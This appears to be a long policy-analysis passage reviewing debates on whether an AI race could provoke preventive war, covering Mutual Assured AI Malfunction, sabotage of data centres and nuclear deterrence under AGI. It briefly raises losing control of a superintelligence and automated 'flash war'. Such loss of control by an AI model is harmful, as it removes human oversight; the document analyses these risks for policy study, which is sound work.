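Much depends on how bad a state thinks it would be to live under a rival with superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it should build one, because the 10% risk is smaller than the 20% risk. By the same reasoning, if an American superintelligence were nearly certain, and as bad for China as annihilation, then even an attack with a 50% chance of causing nuclear war would look worthwhile to China. Probably few leaders would accept this reasoning, since defeated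 countries often recover. Anyone who thinks domination is much better than annihilation will need far stronger evidence before attacking.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt in the last section. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table makes sense only if the second number in each cell belongs to the state choosing the row, which reverses the usual order.) With these numbers, holding back is better unless the chance that the other state races is above 8/9, or about 89%. But someone who believed that winning alone was worth 12 would race even against a rival certain to hold back. People who want to race often do believe something like this, so by setting that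 payoff at 2, Katzke and Futerman assume part of what is in dispute.

In Katzke and Futerman's scenario, one state's lead in AI can provoke war because its rival can see it. Arnold thinks progress is hard to observe. They could both be right, because it is much easier to see that a project exists than to tell how close it is to success, so a rival could know exactly which buildings to bomb but have very little idea how long it could safely wait.

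### Reasons to doubt that governments would strike

*Demonstrating Restraint* notes that authors differ widely over how likely a preventive attack is. Rendall and colleagues argue strongly against racing, but they have serious doubts that such an attack would happen. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and they expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. Missiles could destroy data centres, but both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless activity.

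Scepticism can be a strong protection. If officials in the alarm example thought there was only a 1% chance of a breakthrough before the alarm, they would raise their estimate to about 7% afterwards and do nothing. Many officials seem unsure what to believe. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers.

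This protection could weaken quickly as AI improves. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could push a crisis there into war, even if neither side would have attacked over AI alone.

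In their most dangerous case, then, the rival's progress is easy to see. This fits the alarm example, in which a government is most likely to attack when it has strong evidence of a breakthrough. Secrecy adds to the danger mainly by causing mistaken attacks on rivals that were never close to a breakthrough.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

If uncertainty is the problem, one answer is to end it sooner through faster and more open development. In their chapters in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks this could make relations between states more stable, while AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks the speed of competition is itself the main danger.

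Kreps worries about what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", a period when states are deeply unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. She thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a disastrous misjudgement. She expects AGI to help once it arrives, because it could simulate how a crisis might develop, for instance by estimating how a rival would respond to a blockade. If both sides used such simulations, they might make similar forecasts and be less likely to misread each other.

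Her main historical example is the early nuclear era. The United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 and the Soviet Union from 1949, but the two countries remained deeply uncertain about each other through 1962 and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Much of the danger came after the new technology arrived. AGI could follow the same pattern, especially if governments kept arguing about whether a particular system counted as AGI.

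Brundage expects change much sooner. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks competition already makes companies careless. In 2025 he wrote that outside experts often got a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. The three leading companies all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did.

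Brundage fears that similar pressure will lead armed forces to hand more decisions to machines. This could cause a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do great harm before humans can stop them. He also fears that a state might attack because it believed a rival would soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons. He calls this pre-emptive war, though it is preventive in the sense used here. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of strategic thought, diplomacy and contact between the armed forces. With AI, the situation could change in weeks or months, too quickly for states to repeat that process.

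The disagreement is partly about whether shortening the uncertain period would lower the total risk of war. Suppose, for illustration, that the period lasts 20 years and carries a 2% risk of war each year. The total risk is about 33%. If faster development cuts the period to four years but raises the yearly risk to 10%, the total is about 34%, which is no improvement. Kreps's plan helps only if faster development raises the yearly risk by a smaller factor than it shortens the period. Nobody has good estimates of either factor. Brundage's concerns about automated weapons and weak safeguards are reasons to think the yearly risk would rise a lot.

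If Brundage is right about 2027, the uncertain period before AGI will be short anyway, so speeding up would gain little. If Kreps's longer timeline is right, states may have decades to build the kinds of contact that eventually made the Cold War safer, but they would also have more time to make mistakes.

### What happens if the race becomes more secretive

Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments and leading companies could roughly judge others' progress from published tests, the amount of compute used and information released about new models. The collection's editors suggest that the dispute may depend on whether competitive pressure makes such openness less likely. Kreps accepts that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could end up at a disadvantage, and she mentions that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

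A race would probably increase secrecy, because a state hurrying to gain a lead also has a motive to hide it, both to protect it from theft and to avoid provoking an attack. Rendall and colleagues also expect racing to promote secrecy, although they say that the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared. They doubt that China is racing for superintelligence, but think it might start if the belief in a race takes hold.

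Much of today's openness has commercial motives. Companies publish test results partly to attract customers, and some release whole models for others to use. Kreps points out that the American government's 2025 AI plan supported open models, which outsiders can examine. But a rival can learn little about unreleased models from published ones, and a government that thought it was close to a decisive advantage would have the strongest reason to stop publishing. Openness could therefore disappear at the worst time, when rivals already believed a breakthrough was likely. In the alarm example, a state that starts with an estimate of 30% attacks if it has no information.

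Kreps's account of the danger holds up better under this test than her remedy does. If racing makes states more secretive, going faster shortens the period of uncertainty but increases the uncertainty during it, and gives governments less time to check an alarm. Even the openness she assumes would not solve some of Arnold's problems, since test results and compute totals are imperfect measures of what an AI can do. Kreps suggests that states could become more open through small steps that others can verify. Agreeing on those steps and carrying them out would take time, so states would need to make a good start on them before speeding up could be expected to make anyone safer.

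## The case that threats of sabotage can keep the peace

The danger of attack could also discourage states from racing. If the United States and China each expected the other to wreck any project that came close to superintelligence, neither would gain much by starting one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. MAIM is one of three parts of their strategy for the United States, along with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with China.

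### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate everyone else. If the rival lost control, the AI could endanger every country, including the rival's allies. The project would also be fairly easy to damage, because it would need huge data centres full of expensive hardware. They therefore expect states to sabotage such projects before completion, and expect that a state that foresees this will hold back.

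The possible forms of sabotage make up what strategists call an escalation ladder. It runs from spying and covert interference, through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on AI facilities, to wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest steps gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether anything stronger is necessary.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes relations between AI powers, but the evidence is thin. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives only his own views, David Abecassis asked why no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI were yet visible, apart from export controls. Some sabotage may have stayed secret, but a threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. Mazarr notes in his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials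 assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They describe the default as "unstructured preemption" and say their measures would turn it into something more stable. This claim is more modest and easier to believe, because it requires only that states have the motive and the means to attack, not that the prospect of an attack already deters anyone.

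The measures would make sabotage more limited and more predictable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go, so that the victim of a small cyberattack would not mistake it for the start of a war. They would build data centres away from cities, so that even a physical strike would kill few people. They would disclose what those data centres run, so that a rival could tell ordinary commercial services from an attempt to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could verify where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres. States would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw this as a drastic escalation. That is a lot to ask of a government, because it would leave some of its most valuable technology open to attack.

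### Why retaliation would come too late

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple model of why MAD works. An attacker gains V if its first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, which happens with probability π. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers damage D. It also loses a fixed amount I whether or not the strike succeeds. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

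Suppose that I is 10 and D is 200. If a first strike has a 90% chance of success, any prize worth more than about 33 justifies it. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth more than 1,900. A country with well-hidden missiles is therefore fairly safe even from a very ambitious enemy.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds no such protection in a race for AGI, because a winner that dominates in every field would not have to fear retaliation. A state that wants to stop such a winner has to act before the project is finished, so MAIM relies on sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

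Jervis argued that a state that can survive an attack can safely wait. A state that relies on sabotage, however, has to act on a forecast, and it may lose its chance if it waits for better evidence. Mazarr says MAIM "inverts" the logic of MAD, because Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM keeps both sides ready to strike first.

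Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics rely too heavily on the comparison with MAD. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney had objected that retaliation would be less reliable than under MAD and that a state might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent whoever causes the loss. This answers the objection about culprits but somewhat weakens another part of their case. They also want to use early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and an attack that nobody admits to is a poor way to show which line it was. Their reply also mostly doesn't address Mazarr's point about timing.

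*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues that is closer to MAD. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure, such as data centres. This proposal conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, because the more firmly the United States promised to punish sabotage, the less China's threat of sabotage would restrain it.

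### What a state would need to see

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the "red line", the act that triggers the threat. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it, the deterring state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. The deterring state must also have the ability and the will to act, the penalty must outweigh the gain, and the rival must care about what it stands to lose and gain. He thinks the lack of a good red line is MAIM's main problem.

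Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a similar criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal. They saw no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a threshold they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves, with each generation designing the next. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing research without human help. The idea is clear enough, but a project could approach this threshold gradually, with researchers handing over a little more of their work each month, and no single month's change would look like a good reason for war. A model trained to write better software will probably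 also be better at AI research, and its developers can improve it further after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. No country has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly how much damage would provoke an American nuclear response. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also restrain people. Delaney adds that Russian aircraft near NATO countries are probably more cautious because a NATO country might shoot them down.

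These examples show that a state can be vague about how it will respond, but not that it can be unsure whether the act has happened. Everyone would know if the grid went down, and radar can track an aircraft, but a recursion could begin on machines that had been running ordinary software the day before. Even a rival that believed the threat might go ahead if it thought nobody would notice. The observation problems Arnold raised in his AI Frontiers essay therefore weaken the threat even when nobody makes a mistake.

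Whether a state can interfere in time also depends on how fast a recursion runs. Abecassis worries that one could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. Suppose that a government needs two months to detect and confirm a recursion, and another month to decide and act. It would have nine months left to interfere with a recursion that takes a year, but one that takes six weeks would finish before the government had confirmed it.

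The proposed remedy is transparency, which leads to a circular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But Abecassis points out that a state can't convincingly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with their own spying and add verification later. That could work if spying were already good enough to make the first threats believable, which the critics doubt.

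Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are both easier to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier lines with wider safety margins, so the two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. With earlier lines, governments would have to limit AI well before it was clearly dangerous and give up some of its benefits.

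### Whether sabotage could stop a project

A state must also be able to carry out its threat to stop a project, and Hendrycks and Khoja think states can. The largest data centres give off too much heat to put underground easily, most AI laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A company could protect itself, but doing so would slow its research.

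Rehman and colleagues disagree, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly cause delays. Developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises Abecassis had seen, players representing the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping them. He admits the sample is limited.

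Delay may be enough in some cases. If a country is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by eight, it loses its lead and has less reason to accept the risks of racing. This works best between close rivals, as the United States and China may be. A country that is far behind gains little from delaying the leader by a few months. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

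Their evidence also applies only to AI development today, which they describe as "currently vulnerable". It could become less vulnerable as companies spread their work across more sites or improve their security. RAND's critics add that a state which reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent it. The threat of sabotage is therefore weakest against the rival closest to superintelligence.

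### Whether the rival would back down

Even effective sabotage might not persuade a government to give up. Rehman and colleagues argued that a state that halts its AI programme is about as badly off as one that loses it to an attack, so it might as well keep going and hope the programme survives.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state values winning the race at 100, that trying costs 5, and that a failed project is worth no more than an abandoned one. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, trying is worth 100 × (1 − s) − 5, so the state will give up only if s is above 95%. Abecassis also concludes, without the arithmetic, that a threat merely to block a project deters a state only if it makes failure almost certain.

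There are two ways to deter a state with a lower chance of successful sabotage. One is to threaten wider punishment as well. If a state whose project was stopped also suffered harm worth 100, it would give up once s passed 47.5%. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably need such threats, which carry a much higher risk of escalation. The other way is to make restraint more attractive. If a state that held back could count on its rival doing the same, and valued that outcome at 50, it would give up once s passed 45%. In this example, the reward has about the same effect as the punishment, without the added risk of escalation.

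Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that threats of sabotage are useful even if a rival keeps racing, because the threats would push it towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. That may be true, but the rival would still be racing while under attack, so peace would depend on both sides keeping the sabotage limited.

Delaney separates the claim that MAIM will happen from the claim that it would be good, and divides the first into three parts that events could test. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is trying to stop it:

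- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If both are true, the United States gives way rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, although Delaney doesn't say so. The attacks would therefore fail about two times in five, which is a poor record for something intended to keep the peace. But his second claim counts only attacks that take place. If the threat alone made the United States hold back, the claim would be false even though deterrence had worked, so 25% may understate how often deterrence would work.

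Delaney gives reasons to doubt each step. China's leaders may not believe that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Even if they do, they might hold back from sabotage because they expect to catch up by copying American models or fear an American response. The United States might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. However, a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to accept a deal.

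Delaney thinks that whether such a deal would be worth the risk depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how one compares a future shared with China to one that the United States dominates.

### Whether the threat would calm a rival

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would indeed be dangerous without MAIM. But Rehman and colleagues' deeper objection is that a standing threat of sabotage adds to those dangers. They predict that each side would study the other's AI with near paranoia, leading to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

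The two sides also disagree about who is the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard them as self-defence against a bid for total dominance. The threatened government's view matters more for keeping the peace. A government that believed its project was purely commercial or defensive would be unlikely to accept that foreign sabotage was self-defence.

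Such a government would have good reason to protect its data centres and hide its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say a rival would amply confirm its hostile intentions if it hardened its projects and refused to negotiate after several warnings. That inference is weak, because a peaceful state facing the same threats might also harden its projects and refuse to negotiate. In Jervis's terms, MAIM makes a defensive step look offensive.

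Hardening also gives the state making the threats a preventive reason to act now if it can sabotage its rival this year but may not be able to next year. The rival can see this, so it has a reason to hide its preparations or to attack the means of sabotage first. A summary in Mazarr's essay, written by ChatGPT and endorsed by him, warns that strategies based on threats may encourage secrecy and arms racing. He would rather both countries promised not to attack each other's AI and made their own systems harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), co-written by another of the three RAND critics, also favours resilience. The critics thus recommend much of the protection that Hendrycks and Khoja consider provocative.

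In the earlier example of two peaceful states, if MAIM cut the chance of a rival gaining a decisive advantage from 30% to 10%, a state could tolerate a 51% risk of attack without striking first, up from about 30%. But the threat of sabotage might also raise the risk of attack. If that risk rose from 20% to 40%, the state would still hold back, but at 60% it would strike, even though its rival had become less likely to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of domination to fall by more than the fear of attack rises, while the RAND critics expect the reverse.

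Limited sabotage does far less harm than the surprise attack in that example, so states should be able to live with a higher risk of it. But this helps only while limited sabotage works. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. A state would then have only missile strikes left to threaten. If it saw this coming, it would have to decide whether to use the milder methods while they still worked.

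## The case that states will not attack over AI

Several political scientists doubt that a government would be frightened enough to attack the AI projects of a nuclear-armed rival, as the dispute about sabotage assumes. They accept that AI could change armies and economies, but think that leaders would rarely find an attack worth the risk. Karl Mueller, one of RAND's critics of MAIM, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that an AI race causes a war only if it gives a government a reason to use force and the government then decides that force is worth the risks. He thinks that discussions of AI and war often neglect this decision because they concentrate on the reason.

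### What makes a preventive attack likely

In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine what might lead a government to attack over AI. They ask what would happen between states if AI kept advancing towards AGI, and leave the technical forecasts to others. After considering three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

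Their framework has four variables. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, from a RAND version of the paper. The most complicated variable is the shift in power that a government expects. A large shift is more frightening than a small one. A fast shift leaves less time to copy the rival, find allies or make the small adjustments that keep Powell's declining states at peace. The length of the first mover's lead also matters, because few leaders would start a war over an advantage that would disappear within a year.

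The other variables are how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes war and excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger. A government that expects a stronger rival to leave it alone has no reason to attack.

An invented example shows how these variables combine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival would abuse its AI lead, doing 10 units of harm for each year the lead lasted. An attack has a 40% chance of ending the rival's project for good, and does the attacker 30 units of harm whether or not it works. If the lead would last two years, the attack prevents 4 units of harm on average (10 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.4), far less than the 30 it causes the attacker. If the lead would last 20 years, the attack prevents 40 units and looks worthwhile. But halving any one of the yearly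 harm, the chance of abuse or the chance of success would cut that to 20 units, and the attack would again be a mistake.

The risk of attack is therefore high only if leaders hold several beliefs at once. In the passages Clark quotes, the odds are highest if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country to get AGI to keep its lead. Leaders might then "roll the iron dice" and attack if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and thought force could prevent this without a general war. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because countries that are behind can then hope to catch up.

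The cost of an attack is the least reassuring part of the framework. A missile strike on a nuclear power could be ruinous, but Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI need very little investment. A government has little reason not to try a cheap attack, even if it will probably fail. In the example, an attack that cost 3 units instead of 30 would be worthwhile even against a two-year lead. The low estimate is for war, and it is compatible with a good deal of hacking and sabotage, some of which could escalate. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a retitled version of the paper, keeps the low estimate for war in its abstract but compares scenarios in terms of "preventive attacks", a broader category.

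Burdette and Demelash propose spreading AI development across many hardened data centres to make an attack less likely to succeed. Mueller considers this kind of protection alongside two other approaches, threats and reassurance.

Both versions of the paper find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason for this finding is that a state with AGI knows the technology works and may have better weapons because of it, while a state trying to stop the first AGI has to start a war based on a forecast. Most stories about AI and war instead have the country that is losing the race attack the one that is winning. But the two dangers may be linked, because a country that expected a rival with AGI to attack it would have more reason to strike first.

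Burdette, Mueller and two co-authors took a similar view of AI and war more generally in a July 2025 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

### Why AGI might not cancel nuclear deterrence

The belief that AGI would be militarily decisive is central to the high-risk case. Fearon thinks this belief is wrong, at least between nuclear powers. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on AI remaining weak.

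Before nuclear weapons, a country usually couldn't destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still can't make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon infers that even a country made enormously rich by AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

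He compares older wars to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter most, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win a nuclear crisis if it cares more about the outcome. AGI could change this only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against them.

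A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose there are 200 targets. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% the chance rises to 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five risk of retaliation.

This arithmetic assumes that the failures are independent. If all the weapons depended on one communications network, an attacker might be able to disable them together. Fearon accepts that AI could find new ways to do this, but a state could isolate its nuclear systems from outside networks and use randomised code tables on paper. Any outage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

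The attacker would also have trouble knowing its chances of success. Nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on a real nuclear force, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day. Any estimate such as 99.9% would have to come from simulations, which rest on many assumptions. AGI might make better simulations, but a leader who relied on them would be risking the country's cities, and Fearon points out that it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or badly misleading.

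Fearon draws on a book by Edward Geist, who goes further and argues that results in theoretical computer science show that no AI could combine data from enough sensors to make such a strike reliable, and that decoys can make the problem arbitrarily harder. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI in deception. AI may therefore help with hiding as well as searching.

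Missile defence faces similar problems, and a state that lost confidence in its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Fearon's chapter suggests many countermeasures, including these:

| What AGI might make possible | How a rival could respond |
|---|---|
| Tracking submarines in the open ocean | Keep them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal |
| Finding launchers and bombers | Use decoys, hide the bombers or keep some in the air |
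| Taking control of missiles in flight | Program them before launch so that they need no further contact |
| Shooting down most missiles | Add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably |
| Shooting down every missile | Smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, or hide weapons at sea |

The lakes, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim, might answer Pruet and colleagues' scenario in which AI makes it easy to find submarines at sea. But some of the other measures could make a Hobbesian trap worse. If the United States found a Chinese nuclear device hidden in an American port, it probably would not believe that China had put it there for defence. Missiles that nobody could contact after launch would leave no way to correct a mistake. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers. They would also take time, and a state might feel very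 exposed until they were complete.

He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about a crisis or the early stages of a war, when each side might fear that the other is about to fire. Pre-emptive wars have been rare, but in his view AI could still make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

Opponents can always reply by imagining a more powerful AI, and Fearon has no answer to an AGI that can brainwash a country's leaders. But he argues that if people may assume any ability that the laws of physics permit, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. On that assumption, he says, nobody should race for such a power either, because nobody could trust their own government with it. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do, such as predicting an attack route that a general chose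 by tossing a coin in private.

Fearon's argument does more to suggest that states have little motive to attack than that nuclear weapons would protect AI projects. North Korea's nuclear weapons deter an invasion, but they might not deter a cyberattack on a data centre. A government convinced that a rival's AI threatened its survival might care more about stopping the project than the rival cared about continuing it, and so might prevail. Katzke and Futerman's warning of great-power war assumes that AGI would give a decisive military advantage. If Fearon is right, a state with secure nuclear forces can survive even if a rival gets AGI first, so it has much less reason to start a war on uncertain evidence.

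### How a technical lead becomes military power

AGI could matter a lot without ending nuclear deterrence, because most countries have no nuclear weapons and great powers also fight over stakes smaller than their survival. In his Perry World House essay on AGI, political scientist Alex Weisiger expects better and faster military decisions to bring a country real benefits, but smaller ones than people tend to imagine.

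Intelligence is less useful against an opponent who acts unpredictably. If an attacker chooses between two routes by tossing a coin, even a perfectly intelligent defender who can guard only one will guard the wrong route half the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deception, but it was also a gamble, because the Allies could have surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger thinks AGI might find the best gamble available, but the attack would still be a gamble. The first military AGI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

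Modern firepower destroys equipment quickly, so an AGI could fight only as fast as its country could replace what it lost. Opponents can also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine did when they responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. Fearon adds that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. He suspects that the greatest military benefits will go to the country that uses AGI to make its arms industry much more efficient, which depends more on politics and organisation than on software.

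A rival would have more time to prepare if a country's lead in AI were shorter than the delay in turning AI into weapons. If the United States got AGI six months before China but needed three years to put AGI-designed weapons into service, China would have its own AGI for two and a half years before it faced those weapons, and could use it to prepare. If the United States needed only three months, its weapons would arrive before China had AGI. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks it will take more than a few years after that to spread widely through economies and armed forces. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, one expert says that a three-month lead in AI models could disappear quickly if the other side was better at putting AI to use.

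Weisiger and Fearon expect AI to strengthen defence in conventional war, because attackers have to leave cover and cross ground under increasingly accurate fire. In Jervis's terms, peaceful states could then feel fairly secure. Fearon also suggests that if both sides were hacking each other, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which would make starting a war riskier. He sees an exception if one side could disable the other's military networks while keeping its own safe, but does not know whether this is realistic.

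The argument is weaker if AGI speeds up production as well as planning. In Ukraine, both sides have adapted to each other's weapons. A country whose AI could design factories and run robots might produce its next weapons before a rival had adapted to the last ones. In the coin-toss example, a clever defender might also find a way to guard both routes. These possibilities don't show that a sudden victory is likely, but wars fought at human speed are weaker evidence about wars fought with such AI.

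### What leaders believe about AI

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that governments act on their beliefs, which may be false. Weisiger accepts this, and expects military AI to destabilise politics only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Mueller likewise thinks leaders' expectations matter more for deterrence than how close AGI really is or what it would do. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent could attack even if all of Fearon's technical points were correct.

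A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, warns that countries would take serious risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. It says that many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive, and quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His opinion may influence governments, but it is poor evidence of what presidents and generals think.

A leader would also need a quite specific combination of beliefs to order an attack. A president could think that AI will transform war and still expect China to have equally good AI a year later. Another might expect a permanent Chinese lead but doubt that bombing would prevent it. Exaggerating AI's power is dangerous mainly when a leader is also confident that force would work and that the rival's response would be tolerable.

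Clark argues that people who warn governments about superintelligence may hope to make leaders more careful, but a leader who accepts the warning has more reason to stop a rival. Clark does not think keeping leaders fully informed is enough to solve this problem.

According to The Cipher Brief, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy on 9 January 2026 for getting AI into military use, which declared that speed wins and that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly. But officials could support this strategy because they expect many useful improvements, without believing that one breakthrough would decide the contest with China.

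*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more worrying. It recommends that American officials rehearse, in a scenario exercise, when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the report as suggesting military strikes and says critics widely called the idea reckless. Although the recommendation is not government policy, Chinese officials can read it, and it could strengthen their fear of an American attack.

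The report is also a difficulty for the sceptics because CNAS agrees with much of what they say but still wants the United States to prepare for possible intervention. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. Analysts who accept that AGI's effects are uncertain may still plan an attack to guard against the worst case.

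China's aims are harder to judge, and English-language accounts often depend on American interpretations. CNAS examines these aims through four "lenses" and concludes that China's approach is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but unlike in Silicon Valley, it is not the AI community's main goal in China, and it may never be. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the research and try to make better use of it. Under that strategy, an attack on American laboratories would damage work that China hoped to copy. Mueller also suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company, but does not claim to know what they think.

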